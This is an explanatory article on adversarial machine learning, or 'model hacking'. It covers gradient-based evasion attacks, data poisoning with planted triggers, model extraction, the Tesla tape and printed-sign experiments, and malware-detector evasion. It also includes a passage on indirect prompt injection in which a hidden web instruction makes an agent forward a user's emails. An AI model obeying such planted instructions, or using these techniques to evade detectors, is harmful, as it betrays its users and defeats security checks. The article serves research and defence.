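# Model hacking: attacking machine-learning models to find their weaknesses before adversaries do

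## What model hacking means

Model hacking is the practice of attacking machine-learning models to find their weaknesses before adversaries exploit them. McAfee, a company best known for antivirus software, introduced the name in two blog posts on 19 February 2020. Most researchers call the field adversarial machine learning. The target is a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters fitted to data rather than hand-written rules. Examples include image classifiers, malware detectors and the language models behind chatbots.

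### Two posts and a working definition

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by Steve Povolny and Shivangee Trivedi, is the more careful of the two posts. (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems, such as a camera that reads speed-limit signs.) It defines model hacking as "exploiting weaknesses universally present in machine learning algorithms to achieve adverse results". The next sentence explains that McAfee does this to identify coming problems early, because the industry is changing its technology faster than security can follow. Read strictly, the definition covers anybody's attack, since McAfee's good purpose isn't part of it. An earlier passage defines model hacking more vaguely as "the study of how adversaries could target and evade artificial intelligence", which would include the work of someone who never attacks anything.

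Povolny wrote the other post, McAfee's *Introduction and Application of Model Hacking* (2020), with Celeste Fralick. They found "adversarial machine learning" a mouthful and coined "model hacking" as an easier term, but they use it loosely. They count tampering with training data as model hacking, and they describe how, with full knowledge of a classifier, they made it label a penguin as a frying pan. Yet one passage, probably by mistake, treats "model hacking" as another name for a "black box attack", in which the attacker knows neither the model nor the features it relies on. That would exclude every attack by someone who has the model's internals. They also report no documented case of model hacking "in the wild". Researchers had been doing it for years, so this only makes sense if the term covers attacks by criminals too.

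The best working definition of model hacking is exploiting weaknesses common to learned models in order to expose them before adversaries use them. This differs from Povolny and Trivedi's wording in two ways. It replaces "universally present" with "common", because whether the weaknesses are universal should be tested rather than assumed. It also includes the purpose in the definition, so a thief who uses the same technique is an attacker rather than a model hacker.

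McAfee treats "model hacking" and "adversarial machine learning" as synonyms, though the older field is somewhat wider. Four months before McAfee's posts, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft taxonomy that included the design of attack-resistant algorithms in adversarial machine learning (NIST, 2019).

### Training a model, and running the training backwards

Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts photographs of road signs. The program receives each photograph as a list of numbers $x$ that give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. The model turns that list into a probability for each possible label, such as stop, yield or speed limit 35. Its parameters, written $\theta$, are the internal numbers that determine how it does this. Models can have anywhere from a few to hundreds of billions of parameters, according to Lohn (2020) in *Hacking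 AI*, a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

At first the parameters are more or less arbitrary, and so are the answers. The developer therefore collects photographs for which people have recorded the correct label $y$, and defines a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a single number that measures how wrong the model is on one photograph. A usual choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If that probability is 90%, the loss is about 0.1; if it is 10%, the loss is 2.3. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_\theta L$, lists for every parameter how fast the loss would grow if that parameter went up slightly. The training program moves each parameter a small step the other way:

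$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over many photographs until the loss stops falling. No one writes a definition of a stop sign. The model learns whatever numerical patterns separated the training photographs, and some of those patterns mean nothing to a person.

An attacker can run the same calculation on the other variable. The parameters now stay fixed and the pixels move. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the photograph that makes the loss as large as possible while no pixel moves by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$:

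$$\max_{\delta} \; L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \quad \text{with} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i$$

The change $\delta$ is called the perturbation. If the model gets $x + \delta$ wrong, the altered photograph is an adversarial example. Projected gradient descent is a common way to find one. It computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attack, moves any pixel that is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back within that limit, and repeats these steps.

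Lohn did this to a photograph of Healy Hall, a neo-Gothic building at Georgetown. MobileNetV2, a widely available image classifier, labelled the original a castle with 85.8% confidence, a decent guess for a model with no label for universities. After the attack, it labelled the picture a triceratops with 99.9% confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a person. The loss on the label "castle" rose from about 0.15 to near 10 or higher, since "castle" was no longer among the top three labels and the third had only 0.005% confidence. The attack ran on a free graphics processor from Google.

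The triceratops attack was targeted, meaning that it aimed at one particular wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label $t$ and makes $L(\theta, x + \delta, t)$ small. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. For example, someone who wants a car to speed up needs a targeted attack that makes the camera read a higher speed limit, because a random misreading might well slow the car down.

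The limit $\varepsilon$ is a proxy for people not noticing the change, and it suits digital images better than physical objects. A sticker on a sign changes a few pixels a lot and leaves the rest unchanged. Lohn notes that such attacks do not have to be subtle.

The discussion so far assumes that the attacker can compute the gradient, which requires knowing the model's parameters. An attack with full knowledge of the parameters is a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have them and must either use the target's answers to queries or build a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker controls. The attacker makes adversarial examples against the surrogate and tries them on the target. If they work there too, the attack has transferred.

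Povolny and Trivedi explain the terms slightly differently, using "white box" for open-source systems and "black box" for closed, proprietary ones. This usually matches the definition based on the attacker's knowledge, but the two differ when someone steals the parameters of a closed product and can then make white-box attacks on it. The definition based on the attacker's knowledge is therefore safer to use.

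### NIST's vocabulary

NIST has kept an official set of terms for this field since its 2019 draft. The newest version, Hamin and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), is a draft dated 9 November 2026 and open for comment until 18 December. Its abstract uses "SI systems" (for "super intelligence") where the March 2025 edition used "AI systems". NIST (2026) says in the bulletin announcing the draft that the focus is on attacks against agentic systems, which produce text and also use tools to act on the world. The draft has a new index for those attacks.

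NIST still classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the model's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The terms "white-box" and "black-box" describe the attacker's knowledge, and an attack of any type can be either.

The draft's keywords include evasion and data poisoning. The March 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the reference for finer divisions. It gives every attack type an identifier and classifies it by the property it violates.

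In evasion, the attacker alters an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong, as in the triceratops example. Vassilev and colleagues classify evasion as an integrity violation, meaning an attack that makes a system's output wrong.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training, when an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. In an example from Lohn that needs no break-in, an attacker with a piece of malware first distributes harmless code that resembles it. A learning antivirus program learns to treat code with those characteristics as safe, and the malware then gets through. A handful of poisoned examples can also plant a trigger, so that the model behaves normally until one particular input appears. The 2025 index classifies some forms of poisoning as integrity violations and others as availability violations, since an attacker may want to cause specific errors or just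 make the model useless.

In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many inputs through its normal interface, records the outputs and trains a copy on the pairs. Vassilev and colleagues list it as a privacy compromise. Lohn argues that it matters more for security because it helps with all the other attacks, since a close copy of the target makes an excellent surrogate.

Other organizations divide the subject differently. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) discusses NIST's taxonomy alongside MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP security project's top-ten lists, and argues that each covers only parts of the threat. Cisco has an interest in making this criticism because it is presenting a broader framework of its own, but the criticism is still a reason not to treat NIST's categories as the only natural ones.

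### Neighbouring activities

A model in use runs alongside ordinary software, such as web servers, login systems and databases, which attackers can target instead. In early 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public for advice on securing AI agents. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* lists exploitable authentication and memory-management flaws among the risks that AI agents share with other software. It distinguishes these from the risks that arise when a product combines a model's outputs with the functions of a software system. Model hacking concerns this second group of risks.

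"AI hacking" can also mean using a model to break into something else. Pearce and Severi (2021), in *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a security conference talk, define adversarial machine learning as the "subdiscipline that specifically attacks ML algorithms", and their examples include evading classifiers and stealing models by extraction. SpecterOps' *Learning Machine Learning Part 2* (2022), a tutorial from a security firm, contrasts this with offensive machine learning, Pearce's term for applying machine learning to the problems of breaking into systems. Using a language model to find bugs in a web browser is offensive machine learning, because the browser is the target and the model is a tool.

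Red teaming is harder to separate from model hacking because the two overlap in practice. Pearce was a red-team lead at Microsoft's cloud business. A red team plays the adversary against a particular organisation or product, normally at the owner's request, and uses whatever works, such as a stolen password, a phone call to the help desk or an adversarial example. Model hacking is one technique that a red team may use, but it also happens without a red team, as when McAfee tested cars that its own employees owned and told the manufacturers afterwards. A model hacker in McAfee's sense wants to learn something that holds for other products too, whereas a red team wants to know how a particular product fails.

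With language models, people have stretched "red teaming" to cover any search for bad behaviour, including behaviour that no attacker provokes. CAISI's notice mentions models that do harm "even in the absence of adversarial inputs", for instance by pursuing a goal their developers did not intend. This is a serious problem, but it is not model hacking because there is no attacker. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues also excludes flaws that cause failures outside adversarial use.

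### The definition on four cases

A sticker on a road sign can make a car's camera misread the sign, which is an example of evasion. This fits the definition of model hacking because the camera works, the code does what its programmers wrote, and the error comes from the learned parameters. The sticker must also leave the sign readable to people. One that covered the whole sign would stop a human driver from reading it too, and would reveal nothing about learned models.

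The same case requires distinguishing model-level success, where the model's output is wrong, from system-level success, where the whole product behaves wrongly. Lohn imagines a vision model that reads a stop sign as a 45 mph limit. The car may still stop because its radar detects crossing traffic, its makers programmed it never to cross a blind intersection at speed, or the driver brakes. The wrong reading is enough to make this model hacking, whether or not anyone is in danger.

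Suppose a model server, the program that receives requests and passes them to the model, mishandles memory when a request is too long, and an attacker uses this to run commands on the machine. This is not model hacking, because the bug would still be there if the model were replaced with a payroll program. The attacker may go on to copy or edit the model's parameters, but they gained access through a programming mistake in one product.

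Poisoning a dataset counts as model hacking. Training extracts whatever patterns the data contain, and according to Lohn, the system has no means of separating the desirable ones from the rest. He judges this kind of attack possible for nearly all models. The weakness is generic in the relevant sense because it comes from how people train the whole class of models. If the attacker broke into a database to plant the false records, the break-in was ordinary hacking and only the effect on training was model hacking. Many real attacks would combine the two.

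The hardest case is a hidden instruction on a web page. A user asks an AI agent to summarise a page that contains a sentence, perhaps in white text on a white background, telling the agent to forward the user's emails to a stranger, and the agent does so. Security people call this prompt injection, and Vassilev and colleagues call it "indirect prompt injection" when the instruction arrives through outside material. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* uses "hijacking" for what happens to the agent, which takes in data with malicious instructions meant to make it act harmfully.

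Very little of McAfee's 2020 vocabulary applies to this attack, because the attacker writes a plain sentence and uses no gradient, pixel perturbation or surrogate model. The weakness is still common, since a language model receives its user's request and the web page as one stream of text in which nothing reliably marks which words are commands. CAISI groups indirect prompt injection with data poisoning among the risks distinct to AI agents. The case therefore belongs inside the definition, even though whoever gave the agent access to the emails is partly to blame. An evasion attack on a road sign usually ends in a wrong label, but the 2025 index lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, because an agent that follows a stranger's orders can fail in all three ways.

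### The argument behind the term

McAfee's posts also contain an argument for doing the work, though the authors never set it out step by step. It has four premises:

1. Learned models share weaknesses that come from how people build and train them.
2. Attacks on those weaknesses carry over to closed commercial products.
3. Researchers can get to these attacks before adversaries do.
4. What researchers report gets repaired.

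If all four hold, researchers who attack models early make products safer. Each is a different kind of claim and needs its own evidence.

McAfee's phrase "universally present" means that models share weaknesses. Missy Cummings, then a robotics professor at Duke University, held a similar view, according to Fortune's (2020) report on the traffic-sign work. She saw the problem as a broader weakness in the systems behind self-driving cars, not one specific to Tesla or its camera supplier Mobileye. This is an expert's opinion in a news story. Proper support would require showing that the same sort of attack succeeds on models that differ in design, training data and task, and ideally explaining why.

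Povolny and Trivedi use the term "black box theory" for the claim that attacks carry over to closed products, provided the features and properties of the attack are similar enough. The condition is reasonable, but "similar enough" has to be defined before testing. Otherwise, any failure to transfer could be blamed on insufficient similarity. The evidence has to come from real products, tested by people who do not have the model's parameters, and they should record separately whether the model erred and whether the product misbehaved.

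Getting there before adversaries is a historical claim. Povolny and Trivedi call this one of the "very rare times" when researchers can be ahead, and testing it takes dates: when researchers published an attack, when somebody first used it to do harm, and whether it was really the same attack. (A good deal depends on what "before" means.)

Povolny and Fralick write that defence is possible, much as it is for classic software vulnerabilities. Ten months later, Lohn wrote that machine-learning vulnerabilities often cannot be patched the way traditional software can. Deciding between these views would require a record of what manufacturers changed after a vulnerability was reported, and whether the change survived an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence to work around it.

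Evidence for one premise can also weaken another. A manufacturer can do less about a weakness by updating its own product when the whole class of models shares that weakness. And if attacks built on a surrogate model work against closed products, criminals with a surrogate can use the same method.

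## The traffic-sign and malware experiments behind the term

McAfee's argument for model hacking drew on two projects by its own staff. In one, they put stickers on road signs to fool the camera in 2016 Teslas. In the other, they disguised malicious Android apps to evade a detector they had trained themselves. Both projects are now old, and the cars were already out of date when McAfee published the work in February 2020.

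### Stickers in the laboratory

McAfee's traffic-sign project took 18 months. The researchers first reproduced published attacks on image classifiers. They then trained a classifier on LISA, a public collection of traffic-sign pictures, and connected it to a webcam. They started by altering image files, then turned the alterations into stickers for a physical sign. One set of stickers, with carefully chosen colours, sizes and positions, caused the classifier to classify a stop sign as an "Added Lane" sign. Information Age's *How to hack a self driving car* reports that a stop sign could also be misclassified as a speed limit sign.

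Stop signs turned out to be a poor target. Cars of the time did not brake or otherwise respond to them automatically, so a misread stop sign would have had no effect on the road. Speed limit signs were more promising because Mobileye, an Israeli company that Intel owned, made a camera that read them, and some cars displayed the result to the driver or possibly used it in driving.

The researchers therefore repeated the laboratory work on speed-limit signs. Their classifier recognised a 35 mph sign with 95.93% confidence, and it still read the sign correctly when they covered part of it or placed stickers at random. When they placed the stickers in certain positions, it read 45 mph, which showed that clutter alone did not cause the errors. McAfee reported that the attack also worked on three well-known image-recognition networks (Inception-V3, VGG-19 and ResNet-50), but gave no success rates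 for them.

### One strip of tape

The researchers next tested two cars that belonged to McAfee employees, a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X. Both had a Mobileye camera with the EyeQ3 chip. The researchers did not have the camera's machine-learning model and could see only the speed limit that the car displayed.

They started with four stickers in the positions that had fooled the webcam. The camera almost immediately read 35 as 85. They then removed stickers to find out when the attack would stop working. It still worked with a single piece of black electrical tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3.

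The sticker attack did not work every time. The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) reports 125 tests of various sticker arrangements, run with a Model X over four days. McAfee tried the single strip 43 times, and the camera read 85 in 25 of them, or 58%. With so few tries, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 72%, even if the tries were independent.

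The tape made the project famous, but the four stickers are stronger evidence that attacks carry over to closed products, because their positions came from the laboratory and the commercial camera then misread the sign. The chosen wrong answer may not have carried over, though, because McAfee's published laboratory examples produced a reading of 45, while the camera read 85. McAfee called the result a targeted misclassification but did not report choosing 85 in advance.

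Someone might have thought of the single strip of tape without any machine learning, by noticing that a longer middle bar makes a 3 look more like an 8. To show that the laboratory work mattered, McAfee could have put random stickers on the sign in front of the Tesla, as it had done with the webcam, and compared the error rates. Neither McAfee's post nor The Register's summary includes this comparison.

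### From a wrong reading to a moving car

So far, the researchers had fooled only the model. To find out whether a wrong reading could affect the car's speed, they searched owners' forums and Tesla's release notes. They learned that Speed Assist, a feature Tesla introduced in 2014, could pass the speed limit to the cruise control. Mark Bereza, a McAfee colleague, owned a Tesla with both features, so they used his car to test this.

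The car drove past the altered sign and displayed 85. When the driver double-tapped the cruise-control lever, the system took 85 as its target speed and the car accelerated. A McAfee spokesperson told The Register that once the camera had misread the sign, the cruise control set the wrong speed every time. The only unreliable step was therefore getting the camera to misread the sign, since the rest of Tesla's software worked as designed. The test demonstrated that the attack worked at the system level, which a webcam experiment could not have shown.

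The demonstration had several limits, most of which McAfee reported itself:

- The driver had to switch the feature on in one particular way, after the misreading. McAfee added that this seemed to work only on the first version of Tesla's cruise control.
- The driver braked well before 85, at about 50 mph.
- A 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera did not appear susceptible, though McAfee described its testing of that camera as "very limited".

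Some reporters missed the early braking. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reports that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but that is the difference between the two speed limits, and McAfee's account does not support an increase that large.

The danger to other drivers was probably small. Stumpf (2020) pointed out in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* that the cruise control relied mainly on the presence of a car in front, so the tape could not have made a Tesla ram stopped traffic. McAfee itself expected a driver to notice the acceleration and brake. Povolny told Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, that attackers were unlikely to try this before cars became truly autonomous. In CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, however, Jason Levine of the Center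 for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, described the study as showing how dangerous Tesla's Autopilot could be for everyone on the road. His claim goes well beyond what the test showed, which was one car accelerating with an alert tester at the wheel.

The number of affected cars is also uncertain. McAfee mentioned more than 40 million vehicles, but that figure covers Mobileye's camera system in general. Stumpf estimated that about 50,000 Teslas were vulnerable, and that up to 5.7 million vehicles of all makes might contain an EyeQ3. He found no sign that anyone had run the test on the other makes. A car that only displayed the speed limit would have shown the driver a wrong number without changing its speed.

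### What Tesla and Mobileye said

McAfee told Tesla about the findings on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October. Its policy was to wait 90 days before publishing, but it waited 145 days after telling Tesla and 139 after telling Mobileye. Both companies thanked the researchers and expressed interest, but neither had plans to change the cameras already on the road. Mobileye told McAfee that newer versions handled such signs.

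Tesla did not answer reporters' questions, but according to MIT Technology Review, the company acknowledged McAfee's findings and said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. Povolny said the affected cars could not be upgraded to the newer hardware.

The 2020 camera is the only evidence of a repair, and it is weak evidence. Mobileye may have made its sign reading more robust in general, or the new camera may only have handled this particular piece of tape. Testing one strip cannot distinguish between the two. There is also no evidence that McAfee's report caused the improvement, because Mobileye described the newer versions as already dealing with the problem.

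### Could a person misread the sign too?

A Mobileye spokesperson also told Gizmodo that the company did not consider McAfee's finding an adversarial attack, because stickers on a sign "can confuse a human eye". The spokesperson added that regulators decide the fonts on signs, that the system was built to support human drivers, and that autonomous cars would check what their cameras see against other data, such as crowdsourced maps.

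The objection has some merit. The correct reading of a road sign is the one people would give it. If a vandal repaints the 3 as an 8, the limit on the sign is 85, and a camera that reports 85 is working properly. Extending the middle bar of the 3 is a smaller change of the same kind, so whether a camera is wrong to report 85 depends on how people read the altered sign.

No one in the dispute reported testing whether people would misread the altered sign. McAfee observed that many people who saw it did not realise it had been altered. But someone who misread the sign as 85 might not notice the alteration either, so this is limited evidence that people read it correctly. According to Jalopnik's *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding*, the sign would fool no sober, sighted person. This is plausible for someone studying a photograph, but a driver may have only a second or two to read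 it.

A fair test would be to show drivers the altered sign for about that long and count how many read 85. Mobileye would have a good case if half of them did. It seems much more likely that hardly any would, because turning a 3 into an 8 requires closing the two gaps on its left side, and a horizontal strip does not do that. In that case, the camera that erred in 58% of tries had a weakness that people do not share.

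Even a driver who misread the digit would probably not accelerate to 85. Jalopnik argued that most drivers would doubt a genuine 85 mph sign on a busy city street, but the Tesla accepted the number without checking whether it was plausible. This second failure was in the product as a whole, since Tesla's programmers could have added a rule to reject implausible limits without changing the model.

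Mobileye's remark about supporting human drivers concerns this second failure. Mobileye and Tesla had already fallen out over how Tesla used the technology. In Fortune's *Mobileye Says It and Tesla Are Never Ever Getting Back Together* (2016), Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, accused Tesla of "pushing the envelope in terms of safety" with Autopilot. Mobileye's camera still misread the speed limit, though it may be fair to hold Tesla responsible for what the car did with the wrong reading.

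The tape probably exposed a weakness in how the camera read signs. It doesn't show whether the weakness is common to learned models, since a digit reader with hand-written rules might also confuse an altered 3 with an 8.

### Harman's test track

Four researchers at Harman International's automotive security unit had already tested the same idea more systematically. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) wanted to know whether they could fool a production car's sign reader with printed signs if they had no access to its model and could see only its final output.

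They began with surrogates. They trained two classifiers on photographs of German speed limit signs in eight categories, and these reached 98% and 98.5% accuracy. They then calculated changes to a sign that would make a surrogate read a chosen wrong limit. A printed sign has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light, so they optimised each change over many simulated views at once:

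$$\min_{\delta} \; \frac{c}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} L\big(\theta,\, T_i(x + M\delta),\, t\big) \; + \; \max\big(\lVert\delta\rVert,\, \varepsilon_{\min}\big) \; + \; c_{gs}\, G(\delta)$$

As before, $x$ is the picture, $\delta$ the perturbation and $t$ the attacker's chosen label. The mask $M$ keeps the changes on the sign. Each $T_i$ is a random change of perspective, brightness and size, and $L$ is small when the surrogate gives the label $t$. The second term penalises large perturbations but not those below $\varepsilon_{\min}$, since tiny changes would not survive enlargement and printing. The third term penalises colour, so that the result is grey and could pass for wear or sun damage. The constants $c$ and $c_{gs}$ set the balance between the terms.

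Morgulis and colleagues drew $B = 32$ new random views at every step. Over 3,000 steps, this exposes the perturbation to 96,000 views.

They expected fewer than 5% of their signs to fool the car, and full-size signs are expensive to print, so they filtered the candidates first. They displayed about 1,500 on a television, photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles, and gave the photographs to a classifier they had not used to design the signs. They scored each candidate by how often this classifier misread it from the positions where it read the original sign correctly. About 100 candidates scored above 90%. The researchers then chose by hand which ones to print, looking for high scores and a range of visibility.

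The drive-by tests took place on a track in the Negev desert near Beer-Sheva, Israel. The researchers set up altered and normal signs, drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h over several hours of daylight, and recorded the sign reader's output from the car's internal network. They saw four outcomes. The system read the original limit or did not react, both of which they counted as failures, or it read the limit they had chosen, or it froze for about a minute. They had not expected the freeze and could not explain it, but counted it as a success.

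About 40% of the printed signs fooled the system, and those worked on almost every lap. This is better evidence of transfer than McAfee's strip of tape, because the researchers computed the changes on a surrogate model and selected them using another model before testing any on the car's system.

The 40% figure describes signs that had survived two rounds of selection, so an attacker who printed the original 1,500 should expect a lower rate. It also counts freezes as successes, so the share of signs that produced the chosen speed limit was lower than 40% if any sign succeeded only by freezing the system. The experiment measured only what the system read. McAfee's main addition was to test whether a wrong reading would change how the car drove.

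Morgulis and colleagues claimed the first successful physical adversarial attack on a commercial classification system, but *MobilBye* (2019), which appeared at about the same time, describes attacks on a commercial driver-assistance camera with projected signs. A projected fake sign deceives the camera about what is on the road, though the camera may still read the sign as a person would. Morgulis and colleagues themselves cited work in which Tencent's Keen Security Lab had triggered a Tesla's automatic wipers by showing noise on a screen in front of the car. Their claim is therefore safest when limited to printed signs and commercial sign readers.

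### Malware that looks harmless

For its malware experiment, McAfee used DREBIN, a research collection of Android apps, and followed an attack that academic researchers had published in 2016. The data consisted of about 120,000 harmless apps and 5,500 malicious ones, along with 625 malware samples that featured a family called FakeInstaller. McAfee trained a four-layer neural network on this data to tell malicious apps from harmless ones.

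The network received a list of about 1,500 features for each app and did not run the app itself. A feature could be, for example, a particular API call, which is a request to the phone's operating system. Its value was 1 if the app contained it and 0 if not.

This changes the attacker's problem. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but an app cannot contain 3% of an API call. Removing a feature may also break the malware, so the safer option is to add things. McAfee used the Jacobian-based saliency map approach, a method that looks for the few features with the most influence. In its simplest form here, the attacker computes

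$$\frac{\partial F_{\text{benign}}(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

for every feature $i$ that is absent. This is how quickly the network's probability for "benign" would rise if feature $i$ began to appear. The attacker switches on the feature with the largest value, recalculates, and continues until the network accepts the app.

In the white-box attack, McAfee altered fewer than 10 of the roughly 1,500 features, and the malware evaded the network nearly 100% of the time. The network initially rated one sample as malware with 91% confidence, but rated it as benign with 100% confidence after McAfee added two API calls.

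McAfee also tried a black-box version. It built the altered samples against a substitute model and then tested them on the target, whose detection rate fell from 92% to nearly zero. McAfee did not describe the substitute or explain how similar its training data were to the target's. If both models learned from the same apps and list of features, the attacker had a large advantage that an outsider might lack.

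These results show that a detector of this type can depend heavily on a few features that an attacker can add, but not that working malware got past an antivirus product. McAfee reported changes in features and scores, but did not report that anyone had rebuilt an altered app, installed it on a phone and checked that it still did harm. It also did not report trying the attack on a finished product, although it sold security software and was well placed to do so. A commercial product might also watch what an app does once it runs, and two extra API calls would not necessarily hide that.

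## Generic weakness: why different models can be fooled in the same way

McAfee starts from the premise that learned models share weaknesses. A generic weakness comes from how people build or train a class of models, not from a mistake in one product. To show that a weakness is generic, a researcher has to name the class, define what counts as fooling a model, and find the same failure across the class. If a fault disappears when a developer retrains the same model from a new random starting point, it was specific to that one model.

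Every model in a class may have some input that fools it even if no single input fools them all, just as a burglar may be able to pick every lock on a street without owning a key that opens them all. McAfee's "universally present" is true if each model has its own bad inputs, but carrying an attack over to a closed product takes something closer to a shared key, an input that fools more than one model.

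### CERT/CC's claim about an algorithm

On 19 March 2020, a month after McAfee's posts, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, published note VU#425163. It concerns neural networks trained by gradient descent (the repeated small steps against the gradient described earlier). These networks pass an input through layers of simple calculations. The note calls misclassification under attack a "vulnerability in the algorithm" and says that the standard use of such models "can always be fooled or manipulated" by an adversary who can interact with them.

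The note also has a formal version. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that training found, and let $f(\hat\theta, x)$ be the network's label for input $x$. According to CERT/CC, an attacker can find an $x'$ such that

$$\text{difference}(x, x') < \varepsilon \quad \text{and yet} \quad f(\hat\theta, x) = y, \;\; f(\hat\theta, x') = y'$$

where $y'$ is an "arbitrarily different" label and $\varepsilon$ is "some arbitrary" limit. The note doesn't say how to measure the difference, and "arbitrary" is ambiguous. If it means "however small", a change of a billionth of a brightness level could turn any stop sign into anything. If it means "some particular small number", such as a change too slight for people to notice, the claim is an empirical one that could hold for some networks and fail for others.

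### Small changes that add up

The fast gradient sign method shows how changes too small to matter individually can defeat a model together. It comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Write $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss is roughly its old value plus the effect of each change:

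$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i \, g_i$$

The attacker may move each of the $n$ inputs by at most $\varepsilon$. No term in the sum can then exceed $\varepsilon |g_i|$. The attacker reaches that maximum by moving input $i$ up by the full $\varepsilon$ when $g_i$ is positive and down by the full $\varepsilon$ when it is negative. The best perturbation is therefore

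$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This takes one gradient calculation, whereas projected gradient descent repeats a similar step many times. If $m$ is the average size of the entries of $g$, the loss rises by about $\varepsilon m n$. This rise grows with the number of inputs $n$, even though the limit $\varepsilon$ on the change to each input stays the same.

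For a linear model's score, the calculation is exact. Suppose a detector has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$. It adds the weighted inputs into a score $s$ and reports the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$ that a file is harmless. A score of $-1$ gives 27%. An attacker now moves every input by 0.03 in the direction of its weight's sign:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.03 = 3.0$$

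The score becomes $+2$ and the probability 88%. If the attacker had chosen the directions at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have shifted by only $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.01 \times 0.03 = 0.03$. The aligned changes are no larger, but they shift the score a hundred times as far. A model can therefore tolerate random noise, as McAfee's webcam classifier tolerated randomly placed stickers, and still be fooled by an attacker who knows which direction to make each change.

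The same detector is a counterexample to the strict reading of CERT/CC's statement. If the attacker can change each input by at most $\varepsilon$, the score can rise by at most $100\varepsilon$, so changes smaller than 0.01 per input can't push a score of $-1$ past zero. Standard neural networks also have some safe distance around any input that isn't exactly on the boundary between two labels, because their outputs can change only at a finite rate. In practice, the size of that distance is what matters.

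Gradient descent also seems less essential in this example than the note suggests, because someone who typed in the same 10,000 weights by hand would get an equally weak detector. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) concerns adversarial examples in untrained image networks with random weights.

### How linear are real networks?

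Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks fail for much the same reason as the toy detector. Developers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. In tests on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow's team let each pixel change by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes.

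"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" predicts that attacks should transfer, since networks trained on the same task would all resemble the same linear classifier. The paper tested this by making adversarial examples for a deep network and giving them to a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to stored reference points. When the linear classifier also erred, it chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. When the RBF network erred, it did so 54.3% of the time. The linear classifier's higher agreement fits the prediction, though even the RBF network agreed far more often than chance.

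They also averaged the predictions of twelve networks trained from different random starting points. If the failures were quirks of individual networks, averaging should have removed most of them, but examples designed against just one member still produced an error rate of 87.9% in the whole group. This is good evidence that the weakness survives retraining, but weaker evidence that it extends to different designs or datasets, since all twelve networks had the same design and training data.

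RBF networks are a partial exception. The one Goodfellow and colleagues attacked got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. A product could reject such low-confidence answers. But RBF networks generalise poorly, and when the researchers tried to train deeper ones that resisted attack, the error was high even on the training data.

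*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear assumption directly. Many networks are made up of a great number of pieces, and the output is exactly linear within each one. The original inputs and their adversarial versions lay in different pieces, and the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear assumption. The result does rule out a network that is exactly linear over the whole distance of the attack, but small changes could still add up across many pieces with similar slopes, which would explain why a one-step attack works so often. However, the linear account doesn't explain why training should make a model sensitive to patterns that people can't see.

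### Useful patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that these patterns are useful. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, for example a measure of how furry an animal looks. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it goes along with the label on average:

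$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, y \, f(x) \,\big] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker makes the worst change allowed:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[ \min_{\delta} \; y \, f(x + \delta) \Big] > 0$$

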